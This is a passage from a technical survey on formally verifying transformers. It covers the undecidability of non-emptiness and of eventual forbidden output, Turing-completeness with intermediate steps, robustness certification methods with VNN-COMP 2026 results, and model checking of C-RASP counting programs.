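- the last position holds the required last tile;
- the last position's row and column are equal, so the final row is complete;
- each tile matches the next one, unless it is the last in its row;
- each tile matches the one in the same column of the next row, if there is a next row.

In the fourth layer, the last position averages these records over the whole word. A correct solution gives 0, and a single error gives at least $1/n$. The transformer accepts only if this average is exactly 0, so it accepts some word if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

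Four layers with six heads in total are enough for every puzzle, and only the feed-forward networks that store the lists of matching tiles get larger. In the UHAT proof, by contrast, depth grew with the puzzle. But this construction relies on a less ordinary kind of attention, which averages over exact ties and passes each dot product through a small ReLU network before using it as a score.

### Why a logarithmic number of bits is enough

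The construction doesn't need exact arithmetic. In a word of $n$ symbols, the largest stored number is $T_n$, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits. The smallest fractions that matter are the $1/n$ from a single error and the gaps between $1/r$ and $1/(r+1)$. Each gap equals $1/(2T_r)$, which is larger than $1/(2n)$ because $T_r$ is less than $n$.

Rounding makes the second layer's search inexact but doesn't change which position it finds. If $1/13$ becomes 0.076, then $13 \times 0.076 = 0.988$, which is still closer to 1 than $12 \times 0.076 = 0.912$ or $14 \times 0.076 = 1.064$.

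Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange allow about $4\log_2 n$ bits per number. Their proof assumes that $r$ is at most $\sqrt n$, although it can reach nearly $\sqrt{2n}$, but two extra bits for the fractions are enough to correct for this. A word of a million symbols then needs fewer than 90 bits per number, and doubling the length adds about four. The bit count grows slowly but has no upper limit, so it is enough for grids of any size. Non-emptiness is therefore undecidable for log-precision transformers too.

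### Counting symbols by averaging

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove undecidability for a much simpler model with two softmax layers of one head each, no mask and no positional encoding. The first paper had left open whether softmax alone was enough for undecidability.

Without masks or positional encodings, all copies of a symbol have the same vector in every layer. Whether the model accepts a word can therefore depend only on how often each symbol occurs, so it accepts both *aaabb* and *babaa* or neither. Each word ends with an added marker, where the model produces its output.

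All queries and keys are zero, so every attention score is 0. Softmax and average hard attention then give every position the same weight, so the proof covers both. The zero scores also avoid irrational numbers, because the only exponential is $e^0=1$.

A word of $n$ letters has $n+1$ positions, including the end marker. The embedding gives each symbol its own coordinate, which is 1 for that symbol and 0 for the others. If *a* occurs $x$ times and *b* occurs $y$ times, the first layer's averages are the frequencies $x/(n+1)$, $y/(n+1)$ and, for the end marker, $1/(n+1)$.

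The second layer multiplies. Suppose every position stores the same number $f$ between 0 and 1, and let $u$ be the coordinate that is 1 on *a*'s and 0 elsewhere. Then $\max(0,\, f-(1-u))$ is $f$ on *a*'s and 0 elsewhere. Its average over the word is $x f/(n+1)$, which equals $x^2/(n+1)^2$ when $f=x/(n+1)$.

Each further layer can multiply by another frequency, so $d$ layers can compute any product of $d$ counts, divided by $(n+1)^d$. A polynomial's lower-degree terms would have smaller denominators, so the transformer multiplies these terms by the end marker's frequency until all the denominators are equal. The end marker occurs exactly once, so the numerators don't change. A ReLU network can then add the terms and test whether the sum is positive.

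### An equation as a transformer

Consider the equation $x^2-2y^2=1$ with $x$ and $y$ positive, where $x$ is the number of *a*'s and $y$ the number of *b*'s. The word *aaabb* has six symbols with its end marker:

| Symbol | Count | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 3/6 | 9/36 |
| *b* | 2 | 2/6 | 4/36 |
| end marker | 1 | 1/6 | 1/36 |

The final network computes $9/36 - 2\cdot 4/36 - 1/36 = 0$. For a general word, the same calculation gives

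$$D=\frac{x^2-2y^2-1}{(n+1)^2}.$$

The transformer accepts only if its output is positive, so the network outputs $1/(n+1)^2-|D|$. Because the numerator of $D$ is a whole number, the output is positive if that numerator is 0, and 0 or negative otherwise. For *aaabb* the output is $1/36$, and the transformer accepts. The word *a* also satisfies the equation, with $y=0$. To exclude it, the network takes the minimum of this output and the frequency of *b*, which is positive only if the word contains a *b*.

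The transformer accepts all ten arrangements of three *a*'s and two *b*'s. The next solutions are 17 *a*'s with 12 *b*'s and 99 *a*'s with 70 *b*'s, and there are infinitely many more.

Changing the equation to $x^2=2y^2$ only removes one term from the final network, but it makes the language empty. 2 divides any square an even number of times, so it divides $x^2$ an even number of times and $2y^2$ an odd number of times, and the two can't be equal. A tester would see only rejections, including some where the two sides are nearly equal. With 99 *a*'s and 70 *b*'s, the network compares $9801/28900$ with $9800/28900$, and some longer words come even closer. The rejections alone don't prove that the language is empty. The proof needs the argument about factors of 2, which is specific to this equation.

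### Hilbert's tenth problem

In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a general procedure to decide whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no such procedure exists. They showed how to translate any Turing machine and its input into a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the machine halts. This remains true when solutions must be non-negative, as counts of letters are.

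Given an equation, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues assign a letter to each of its variables and build a transformer that accepts a word if and only if the word's letter counts solve the equation. An algorithm for non-emptiness could therefore decide whether any such equation has a solution.

The construction so far needs one layer per multiplication, and a polynomial can have any degree. The proof keeps to two layers by adding variables, each with its own letter in the input. For example, setting $u=x^2$ turns $y^2=x^3-2$ into $y^2=ux-2$, and both of these new equations have degree two. The solution $x=3$, $y=5$ becomes a word with three *a*'s, five *b*'s and nine *c*'s. The transformer checks both equations in parallel and accepts if both hold. Any polynomial equation can be broken into quadratic ones this way, which makes the input longer but adds no layers.

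The two-layer construction doesn't need exact arithmetic either. It divides by at most $(n+1)^2$, so fractions with numerators and denominators of about $2\log_2 n$ bits are enough. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the precision as finite but unbounded, meaning that each word needs only finitely many bits but no fixed number is enough for all words.

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also tested whether training can produce non-linear counting. They trained softmax transformers without positional encodings on words of up to 500 symbols, to recognise those whose number of *b*'s is at most the $k$-th power of their number of *a*'s, for $k$ from 1 to 5. The best models correctly classified about 99% of new words in this length range and at least 94% of words with 501 to 1,000 symbols. Training can therefore approximate such a rule well, but the undecidability proof needs the exact rule, because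 a single accepted word is enough to make a language non-empty.

### One layer

This proof requires more than one layer, because a single layer averages only once and never multiplies two counts. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues prove that non-emptiness is decidable for one-layer transformers with average hard attention and no masks or positional encodings.

The end marker attends to every copy of whichever symbols score highest. Only finitely many sets of symbols can score highest, so an algorithm can treat each set separately. Within one set, the result of attention is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums of symbol counts with fixed rational coefficients. The ReLU network splits into finitely many linear cases, and multiplying by the denominator leaves linear inequalities such as $3x-2y>0$. Algorithms for integer linear inequalities can decide whether some counts satisfy them.

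The question remains open for one softmax layer, and *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) also reports that the counting paper leaves it unresolved. If all scores are equal, the hard-attention argument applies unchanged. Otherwise, softmax multiplies each count by $e^{\text{score}}$, which is irrational for every rational score except 0. The inequalities are still linear, but the standard algorithms assume rational coefficients.

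### Models that write intermediate steps

A single pass through a transformer always ends, so running the model on a given prompt always produces a verdict. Undecidability has so far come only from the unlimited number of prompts. But a model that uses chain of thought writes intermediate steps before it answers. It appends each symbol it outputs to its input and runs again until it outputs a symbol that ends the process. It may never output that symbol, so running the model may not produce a verdict even on a single prompt.

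Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved in 2021 that transformers with average hard attention are Turing-complete when they generate output in this way. For every Turing machine, there is a transformer whose intermediate steps carry out the same computation. At each step, attention has to search all the symbols written so far for the one currently in the memory cell under the machine's head. It is unclear how to do this with softmax.

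Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, avoid the search by simulating a counter machine. A counter machine has a finite set of states and a few counters that hold whole numbers. Each rule tests whether certain counters are zero and then adds fixed amounts to them. The transformer writes each rule's name as it applies the rule. It can then find a counter's current value just by counting how often each rule's name occurs in the text.

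Their example tests whether a word has an even number of *a*'s. The counter equals the number of *a*'s minus twice the number of $s$'s written so far. Rule $s$ applies while the counter is positive and subtracts 2. Rule $t$ applies when the counter is 0 and accepts. On *aaaa* the counter goes through 4, 2 and 0, and the model writes $s$, $s$, $t$. On *aaa* it goes through 3, 1 and −1, and the model stops and rejects because no rule applies to −1.

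Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that counter machines can compute everything a Turing machine can. A row of memory cells containing 0s and 1s can be read as a binary number and stored in one counter. To shift the row by one cell, the machine doubles the number by repeatedly subtracting 1 from that counter and adding 2 to another.

The proof by Jiang and colleagues assumes that the model multiplies attention scores by $\log n$, so that attention can stay focused on a few positions as the text gets longer. It also assumes that the feed-forward networks contain units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, which makes comparisons of counts exact. ReLU networks can approximate such a jump as closely as needed for any given length, but not for all lengths at once. The proof also allows the model to generate any number of intermediate steps.

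Finally, with a causal mask but no positional encoding, the construction works only for languages where the order of letters doesn't matter or is fixed in advance, as when all *a*'s come before all *b*'s. The construction relies on formal counting programs written in a small language called C-RASP. These programs can't recognise palindromes, for example, even with intermediate steps. A relative positional encoding, which changes a score according to the positions of the two symbols, removes this restriction. Jiang and colleagues use the same encoding for every machine.

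With this encoding, the model stores the order of the letters in the length of its text. For the prompt *aba*, it writes filler symbols until the text has 21 symbols. In binary, 21 is 10101. The digits after the first 0 are 101, which mark the *a*'s in positions 1 and 3. The model then does the same for the *b*'s and uses the two lengths as starting values for the counters. This is enough for a proof but very slow, because a prompt of $n$ letters needs a text of at least $2^{n+1}$ symbols. A 20-letter prompt needs more than two million symbols before the simulation starts.

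Trained models can follow counter machines on inputs of moderate length. Jiang and colleagues trained models on tasks such as recognising prime numbers and checking multiplications, using inputs of up to 100 symbols. On inputs of 201 to 300 symbols, accuracy was at least 99.7% for numbers written in unary. For binary numbers, it was 100% with the relative encoding and 0% without it.

### Why eventual output is undecidable

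No algorithm can decide whether a given model ever outputs a forbidden symbol on a given prompt. One can translate any Turing machine into a transformer that outputs the forbidden symbol when the machine halts, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

The same argument works for one fixed model. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, given a description of it. If a transformer simulates a universal machine, no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether the forbidden symbol will appear. Running the model will eventually reveal a violation if there is one, but a long run without the symbol doesn't rule out a later violation.

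Emptiness, universality and equivalence, which are questions about all prompts, are also undecidable for transformers with intermediate steps. Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no algorithm can decide whether the language a Turing machine recognises has a given property, unless all machines have the property or none do. The translation extends this result to these transformers.

### Premises that hardware does not meet

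All these results need inputs or outputs of unlimited length, and most also need precision that grows. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that these assumptions describe a family of ever larger models, while a company deploys a single model with fixed precision and a fixed context window (a limit on how much text it can process at once). They accept the theorems as statements about resources, but not as proof that any deployed transformer is Turing-complete.

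Suppose the transformer for $x^2-2y^2=1$ uses fixed precision, keeping 16 bits after the binary point and rounding down. For a word of $n$ letters, its output is positive only if $1/(n+1)^2$ is still positive after rounding. The transformer therefore rejects every word of 256 or more letters, because this value rounds to 0. Acceptance depends only on the letter counts, so a verifier could settle emptiness by testing the 32,896 pairs of counts for shorter words.

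Models with intermediate steps don't always need growing precision. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, simulate any Turing machine with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision, if the context window is long enough. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single fixed-precision transformer can't be Turing-complete. The two results are compatible because Li and Wang let the window grow with the memory the computation needs.

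If the window is also fixed, the outcome depends on how the software selects the model's next input. Cui and colleagues show that replacing old text with a fixed-length summary leaves the system with only a constant amount of memory. The software can instead give the model the front of the text, then delete the first symbol and add the model's new symbol at the end. The text then stays the same length, and the available memory is proportional to the length of the prompt.

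In this second arrangement, whether a given prompt leads to the forbidden symbol is decidable, because a text of constant length has only finitely many possible contents and must eventually repeat if the model doesn't stop. Whether any prompt leads to the symbol is still undecidable, as is the corresponding question for Turing machines that can use only the cells their input occupies. Fixed precision and a fixed window are therefore not enough for decidability when the prompt can have any length.

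## Small changes to one input: robustness certification

Most tools that verify neural networks take one known input and check whether any small change to it would change the output. If no such change exists, the network is robust at that input. This check doesn't cover all prompts, or even all prompts up to some length.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) defines robustness for a model that sorts sentences into classes. The model turns each word into a vector, and a change may move the vectors of selected words by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. The model is robust if its original class still scores higher than every other class after every such change. The certified radius is the largest $\epsilon$ for which a verifier can prove robustness.

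The same method can cover word substitutions. If each of 50 words has five synonyms, the sentence has $6^{50}$ versions, or about $8 \times 10^{38}$. That is too many to test individually, but a verifier can check them all at once if $\epsilon$ is large enough to reach every synonym's vector.

### ReLU networks and 3-SAT

The feed-forward part of a transformer is a ReLU network, and robustness is hard to decide even for ReLU networks alone. Guy Katz and others claimed in 2017 that finding a violation is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and simple specifications.

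The reduction starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a list of clauses with three parts each. The network has one input $x_i$ per variable, which can be any number from 0 to 1. For the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", the network computes $\max(0,\, x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$. On inputs of 0 and 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.

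An input such as 0.5 is neither true nor false, so the network also computes $x_i - \max(0,\, 2x_i - 1)$ for each variable. This term is 0 when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output is the sum of all these terms, none of which is negative, so it is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

The output is positive at the input with 0.5 everywhere. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, it stays positive under every allowed change exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment, so certifying robustness is co-NP-hard.

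Finding a violation is in NP, with a certificate that lists whether each ReLU unit's input is positive. Once this list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a violating input in polynomial time if one exists. Guessing the violating input directly would work only if some violating input has a short description. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of the same paper, proves the required bound on the description's length, which was missing from an earlier proof, and extends NP membership to all piecewise linear activation functions.

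Verification tools can still solve many such instances. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, includes a set of 100 random 3-SAT formulas turned into ReLU networks, half of them satisfiable. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 (*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). These formulas have at most 100 variables, and random formulas of that size are far easier than the worst case.

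### Softmax and Tarski's problem

Softmax contains the exponential function, which no finite list of linear cases can reproduce. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that verifying networks with smooth activation functions is equivalent to an open problem posed by Alfred Tarski.

Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, and the phrases "for all" and "there exists" is true. He asked whether such an algorithm exists when statements may also contain the exponential function, and nobody knows yet. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that one does if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

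Attention with softmax leads to the same question. With two scores, the first weight is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{s_2-s_1}},$$

which is the sigmoid function of $s_1 - s_2$, a standard smooth activation function. Conversely, for an input of fixed length, robustness of a softmax transformer is a single statement of the kind Tarski considered. An algorithm for his problem would therefore decide it.

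The difficulty is in checking exact equality. An algorithm can compute an output to more and more digits until it is clearly above or below a threshold, but if the output lies exactly on the threshold, no number of digits is enough to confirm it. Isac and colleagues note that reachability, the problem of whether some allowed input leads to a given kind of output, becomes NP-complete if the answer may be wrong by some small tolerance.

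### Quantised networks

Quantised networks store numbers in a few bits, so Tarski's problem doesn't arise for them. An algorithm could in principle try every allowed input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can stay the same or go up or down by one brightness step, there are about $10^{1466}$ images to try.

Running the network once is enough to check a violating input, so the problem stays in NP for ordinary bit widths. It also stays NP-hard, since the 3-SAT construction needs only small whole numbers and becomes simpler when every input is 0 or 1. Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved in 2021 that bit-exact verification of quantised networks is PSPACE-hard for specifications written in bit-vector logic. That doesn't contradict NP membership, because this logic allows bit widths to be written in binary, so a specification can include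 numbers with exponentially many bits.

Quantisation doesn't make verification easy in practice either. VNN-COMP 2026 included three traffic-sign networks that reduce most of their weights to $+1$ or $-1$. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, found violations in 36 of 45 cases. No tool certified any of the remaining nine, so their robustness remains unknown.

### Replacing curves with lines

*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) explains that verifiers for larger networks are usually sound but incomplete, because exact verification is often infeasible. These verifiers compute a set that contains every possible output but is simpler than the exact set of outputs. If every point in this larger set has the right class, the network is robust.

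In bound propagation, a common method, the verifier bounds each number in the network above and below by linear functions of the input. Additions and multiplications by fixed weights keep these bounds linear. At a ReLU whose input $z$ lies between $-1$ and 3, the verifier bounds the output between two straight lines. The upper line, $0.75(z+1)$, joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that interval. The lower line is $\alpha z$, for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.

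At the end, the verifier has a linear lower bound on the difference between the original class's score and each other class's score. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find, because each input takes the value at one end of its interval. If the minimum is positive for every other class, the model is robust over the box, but a negative minimum may only mean that the bound is loose.

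The choice of $\alpha$ can decide whether the proof succeeds. Take the function $\max(0,x) - x + 0.2$, which is never less than 0.2 for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. With $\alpha = 0$, the lower bound is $0.2 - x$, which falls to $-0.8$. With $\alpha = 1$, the lower bound is 0.2, which proves that the output is positive. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, searches for good values of $\alpha$ automatically.

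If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. Splitting a ReLU at 0 gives two cases, and the ReLU is exactly linear in each. After enough splits, a ReLU network is linear in every case, so the method becomes complete, but $n$ units can produce $2^n$ cases.

### Softmax over two scores, by hand

Suppose $s_1$ lies between 1 and 2, and $s_2$ between 0 and 1. The first weight ranges from 0.5, when both scores are 1, to 0.881, when $s_1$ is 2 and $s_2$ is 0.

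A verifier that bounds the numerator and the denominator separately gets much looser bounds. The numerator $e^{s_1}$ lies between 2.72 and 7.39, and the denominator between 3.72 and 10.11. Dividing the extremes gives a weight between 0.27 and 1.99, although no weight can exceed 1. The upper bound combines $s_1 = 2$ in the numerator with $s_1 = 1$ in the denominator.

The form $1/(1+e^t)$ with $t = s_2 - s_1$ avoids this, because $t$ occurs only once. Here $t$ lies between $-2$ and 0, and the verifier encloses the weight in two steps:

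1. The curve $e^t$ lies below the line $1 + 0.432t$ through its endpoints and above its tangent at $t=-1$, which is $0.368(t+2)$. The denominator $d = 1 + e^t$ therefore lies between 1 and 2.
2. On that interval, the curve $1/d$ lies below the line $1.5 - 0.5d$ and above its tangent at $d = 1.5$, which is $1.333 - 0.444d$.

Putting the lines together gives

$$0.444 - 0.192t \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^t} \;\le\; 0.632 - 0.184t.$$

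| $t$ | Lower bound | True weight | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 0.829 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| $-1$ | 0.637 | 0.731 | 0.816 |
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.632 |

The largest gap is at $t=0$, where the tangent to $e^t$ is too low by 0.26. Wider intervals increase the gap. If both score intervals are twice as wide around the same centres, the same tangent falls below 0 at the left end, and the upper bound on the weight rises to 1.58. Moving the tangent point left keeps the tangent above 0 but loosens the bound on the right.

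Unlike intervals, linear bounds preserve the relationship between scores that depend on the same input. Suppose $s_1 = 1.5 + x$ and $s_2 = 0.5 + x$, with $x$ between $-0.5$ and 0.5. The score intervals are the same as before, but $t$ is always $-1$ and the weight is always 0.731. A verifier can find this by subtracting the linear functions, which cancels $x$, but it can't find it from the intervals alone.

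*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest bound that score intervals alone allow on the weighted sum that attention computes, rather than bounding each weight separately. The maximum occurs with every score at one end of its interval. For $n$ positions that leaves $2^n$ combinations, but the paper proves that only about $n$ can give the maximum. The positions with the highest values get their highest scores and all others get their lowest, so the verifier only has to sort the positions by value and find where to divide the list.

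We can apply this to the three-letter example from the beginning, with values 8, 2 and 0 and scores 1, 0 and 1. Softmax gives 3.69, just short of the 3.8 needed to accept. The worst case raises the score of the value 8 and lowers the other two. If each score can change by up to 0.03, the result is at most 3.799, so the rejection is certified. If each can change by up to 0.031, the result can reach 3.803, which the model accepts.

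Any tighter bound has to use information beyond the intervals, such as how the scores depend on each other or on the values. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report higher certified rates on small image models, with a fraction of the computation that branch and bound requires.

### Why attention is harder to bound than ReLU

A ReLU network multiplies only by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies queries by keys and then attention weights by values, all of which depend on the input.

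Suppose a query coordinate $q$ lies between $q^L$ and $q^U$, and a key coordinate $k$ between $k^L$ and $k^U$. Neither $q - q^L$ nor $k^U - k$ can be negative, so their product can't be either. Multiplying it out gives a linear upper bound:

$$qk \;\le\; k^U q + q^L k - q^L k^U.$$

Liu and colleagues attribute this bound to Zhouxing Shi and others, who introduced linear bounds for transformers in 2020. If both coordinates lie between $-1$ and 1, the bound on their product is $q - k + 1$. This is too high by 1 at $q = k = 0$, and by 4 at $q = 1$, $k = -1$, where the bound is 3 and the product is $-1$.

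A score is the sum of many such products, so with 64 coordinates the errors at $q = k = 0$ add up to 64. Transformers usually divide the score by the square root of the number of coordinates, here 8, which leaves an error of 8. Softmax then applies the exponential function, which gives $e^8$, or about 2,981, instead of the correct value $e^0 = 1$. The softmax denominator sums these exponentials over all positions, so a loose bound at one position also loosens the bounds on the weights at all the others. The next layer starts from these wider bounds.

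A ReLU often causes no error, because it is linear whenever its input can't change sign. A product of two varying numbers is never linear on a box, so splitting the box reduces the error, but no finite number of splits removes it.

Liu and colleagues reduce it by using a second upper bound, which for the example is $k - q + 1$. It is exact at $q=1$, $k=-1$, where the other is worst. The smaller of the two bounds is always valid but isn't linear, and carrying both through every operation would double the work each time. They observe that

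$$\min(A,B) = A - \max(0,\, A-B),$$

so the combination contains just one ReLU, to which all the existing methods for ReLU apply. One version of their tool picks a bound by a fixed rule, and a slower version searches for the best slope. On 1,400 tasks with ten sentiment classifiers, including the compressed language model TinyBERT, it was more precise than the method of Shi and others on most tasks.

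In 2021, Gregory Bonaert and others instead adapted zonotopes to transformers. A zonotope describes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between $-1$ and 1. If two numbers contain the same unknown, the verifier can cancel it, as with $x$ above. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* uses the same technique for language models.

### What current tools certify

VNN-COMP 2026 provides the best direct comparison of verification tools on transformers. Its vision benchmark has two image classifiers, one with two layers and one with three. Both have three attention heads and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They classify small colour photographs into ten classes and get about 60% of them right. Each of the 3,072 numbers in an image may change by up to $1/255$, which is one brightness step. The tools had 100 seconds for each of 200 images. The five tools below ran on one GPU with 24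 GB of memory.

| Tool | Images certified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 61.5% |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 55.5% |
| PyRAT | 70 | 35.0% |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 31.5% |
| n2v | 20 | 10.0% |

A sixth tool, ACT, reported all 200 cases as certified, but that result needs confirmation. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and on a benchmark of convolutional image classifiers it certified 35 images, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. False certificates are also hard to detect among the 200 cases, because the vision benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack found a violation.

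They also removed the images that a basic version of bound propagation could easily certify, so the percentages measure success on moderately hard cases, not the share of all images that a tool could certify. Ladner and colleagues do report that share for a convolutional network. The network classifies 83.5% of the same kind of photographs correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at $2/255$, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

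The number of inputs that can vary matters more than the size of the network. The competition also tested image generators with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some containing vision transformers. Only five input numbers could vary, and the best tools settled 20 of 21 cases. Architecture also matters. α,β-CROWN certified all 18 cases for a convolutional network with 138 million parameters, though with about 20 minutes per case and, in some cases, only one pixel allowed to change.

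These transformers are tiny compared with deployed language models. Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT in September 2026 as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

### The region a certificate covers

A robustness certificate covers every point within the stated distance, including the roughly $10^{1466}$ slightly altered versions of a photograph. It doesn't cover a different photograph, or the same one shifted sideways by a pixel, because the shift can change many pixel values by far more than one brightness step. For text, a certificate for word substitutions doesn't cover inserting or deleting a word, which changes the length and shifts every later word.

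When the region is defined over embeddings, it also contains many vectors that correspond to no word. The network may violate the property at one of these vectors, but no user could type that input. A paraphrase, however, can lie far outside the region.

The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, covers a safety property involving questions to a chatbot, such as whether the user is talking to a human. Its designers generated rewordings of each question, turned them into vectors with a language model, and took the smallest box containing those vectors. The tools had to determine whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the right class. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, certifying 418 and finding violations in 662.

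The verified classifier has only 128 hidden units. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the vectors, and a rewording that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box.

A certificate also depends on how the network does arithmetic. Many verifiers treat that arithmetic as exact, but the deployed network rounds. Ladner and colleagues warn that the verdict in cases very close to the boundary can change with the numerical details of how the network runs.

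Verifiers can have bugs. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the regular track of the 2026 competition, and NeuralSAT gave 94. When a tool reports a violation, the organisers can check it by running the network on the reported input. They have no such check yet for a robustness result, and a long-term goal of the competition is to require tools to supply a proof with each one.

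## Counting programs in place of transformers: model checking C-RASP

Robustness certificates cover only the neighbourhood of one input. To prove a property for words of every length, we can try replacing the transformer with a simpler program that accepts the same words, and then verify the program. For softmax transformers, the leading candidate for writing such programs is C-RASP, the small counting language from the Turing-completeness proof. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls it the standard formalism for studying what softmax models with a causal mask can do.

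### A program for balanced brackets

A C-RASP program is a list of rules, each of which computes one value at every position of a word. Some rules give true or false, and others give whole numbers. The basic operation counts the positions, up to and including the current one, where a condition holds. Rules can also add, subtract and compare counts. The program accepts a word if its last rule is true at the last position.

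Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, introduced the language. One of their examples recognises balanced brackets:

```
opens      = count of [
closes     = count of ]
violation  = opens < closes
violations = count of violation
accept     = (violations = 0) and (opens = closes)
```

On the balanced word `[[]]`, the rules give these values:

| Symbol | `[` | `[` | `]` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
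| opens | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| closes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| violations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| accept | no | no | no | yes |

On the unbalanced word `[]][`, they give these:

| Symbol | `[` | `]` | `]` | `[` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| violations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| accept | no | yes | no | no |

The second word has two opening and two closing brackets, so comparing the totals at the end isn't enough to reject it. The program rejects it because the third symbol is a closing bracket with no open bracket to match, and the violation count never decreases.

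### What connects the programs to transformers

Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program can be compiled into a softmax transformer with a causal mask and no positional encoding. As in the earlier counting proof, equal attention scores turn counts into averages. With a start symbol before the word, position $i$ gets each count divided by $i+1$. In `[[]]`, the third symbol gets 2/4 for the opening brackets and 1/4 for the closing ones. The fractions have the same denominator, so comparing them is equivalent to comparing the counts. They can differ by as little as $1/(i+1)$, and the transformer uses layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, to turn this difference into a clear yes or no. The transformer needs one layer for each level of nested counting, so the bracket program needs two.

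Conversely, every softmax transformer with a causal mask, fixed precision and no positional encoding has an equivalent C-RASP program.

However, C-RASP can't test whether a word contains an even number of *a*'s among other letters. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues prove that when the order of the letters doesn't matter, C-RASP can express only linear conditions on their counts, such as "more *a*'s than *b*'s". Since they also trained transformers to approximate non-linear conditions, they conclude that C-RASP only partly characterises what transformers can learn efficiently.

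*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) connects C-RASP to training. It studies an idealised learner that, for each $n$, picks a transformer with a context window of $n$ symbols. The transformer must agree with the target on every word of up to $n/2$ symbols and come close to minimising a measure of complexity. If a C-RASP program defines the target, then from some $n$ onwards the chosen transformers are correct on all words of up to $n$ symbols. The proof works because the complexity measure leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, and each wrong one eventually fails on a word within the training range.

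This theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the target on all short words. It does not cover gradient descent on a sample, and it does not specify how large $n$ has to be. C-RASP is also only conjectured to capture every language on which transformers generalise to longer words.

The experiments fit the conjecture well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on words of up to 50 symbols and tested them on words of up to 150, using 17 regular languages (those that finite automata recognise). Thirteen of these languages have a C-RASP program if programs can use some positional information, such as whether a position is even. The transformers generalised on those 13 languages and failed on the other four.

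### Checking a multiplication by counting

Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one word. Universality (whether a program accepts every word) is also undecidable, because a program can negate its output. So are equivalence and inclusion (whether one program accepts every word that another accepts).

Like the proof for softmax transformers that multiply averages, this one starts from Hilbert's tenth problem. It splits a polynomial equation into steps of the form $x = c$, $x + y = z$ and $x \cdot y = z$. Counts handle the first two directly. C-RASP can't multiply two counts, but it can check a multiplication that the input word writes out in full. For $2 \cdot 3 = 6$, the word is

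`xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY`

with spaces added only to make it readable. It has two *x*'s, three *y*'s and six *z*'s, and the capital letters are separate symbols. The program has to check that every block of *z*'s is as long as the block of *x*'s. It can't restart a count at each block, so a block of *Z*'s follows each block of *z*'s and brings the difference between the two counts back to 0. At every *y*, the number of *z*'s minus the number of *Z*'s must equal the number of *x*'s. At every *Y*, the difference must be 0. Other rules enforce the order of the letters.

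The input then concatenates the words for all the steps, with separators between them, and the program checks that each variable has the same count in every step that uses it. The program accepts some word if and only if the equation has a solution. Two levels of nested counting are enough, so the result already holds for transformers with two layers. With one level, equivalence is decidable by a 2025 result of Chen, Ma and Li.

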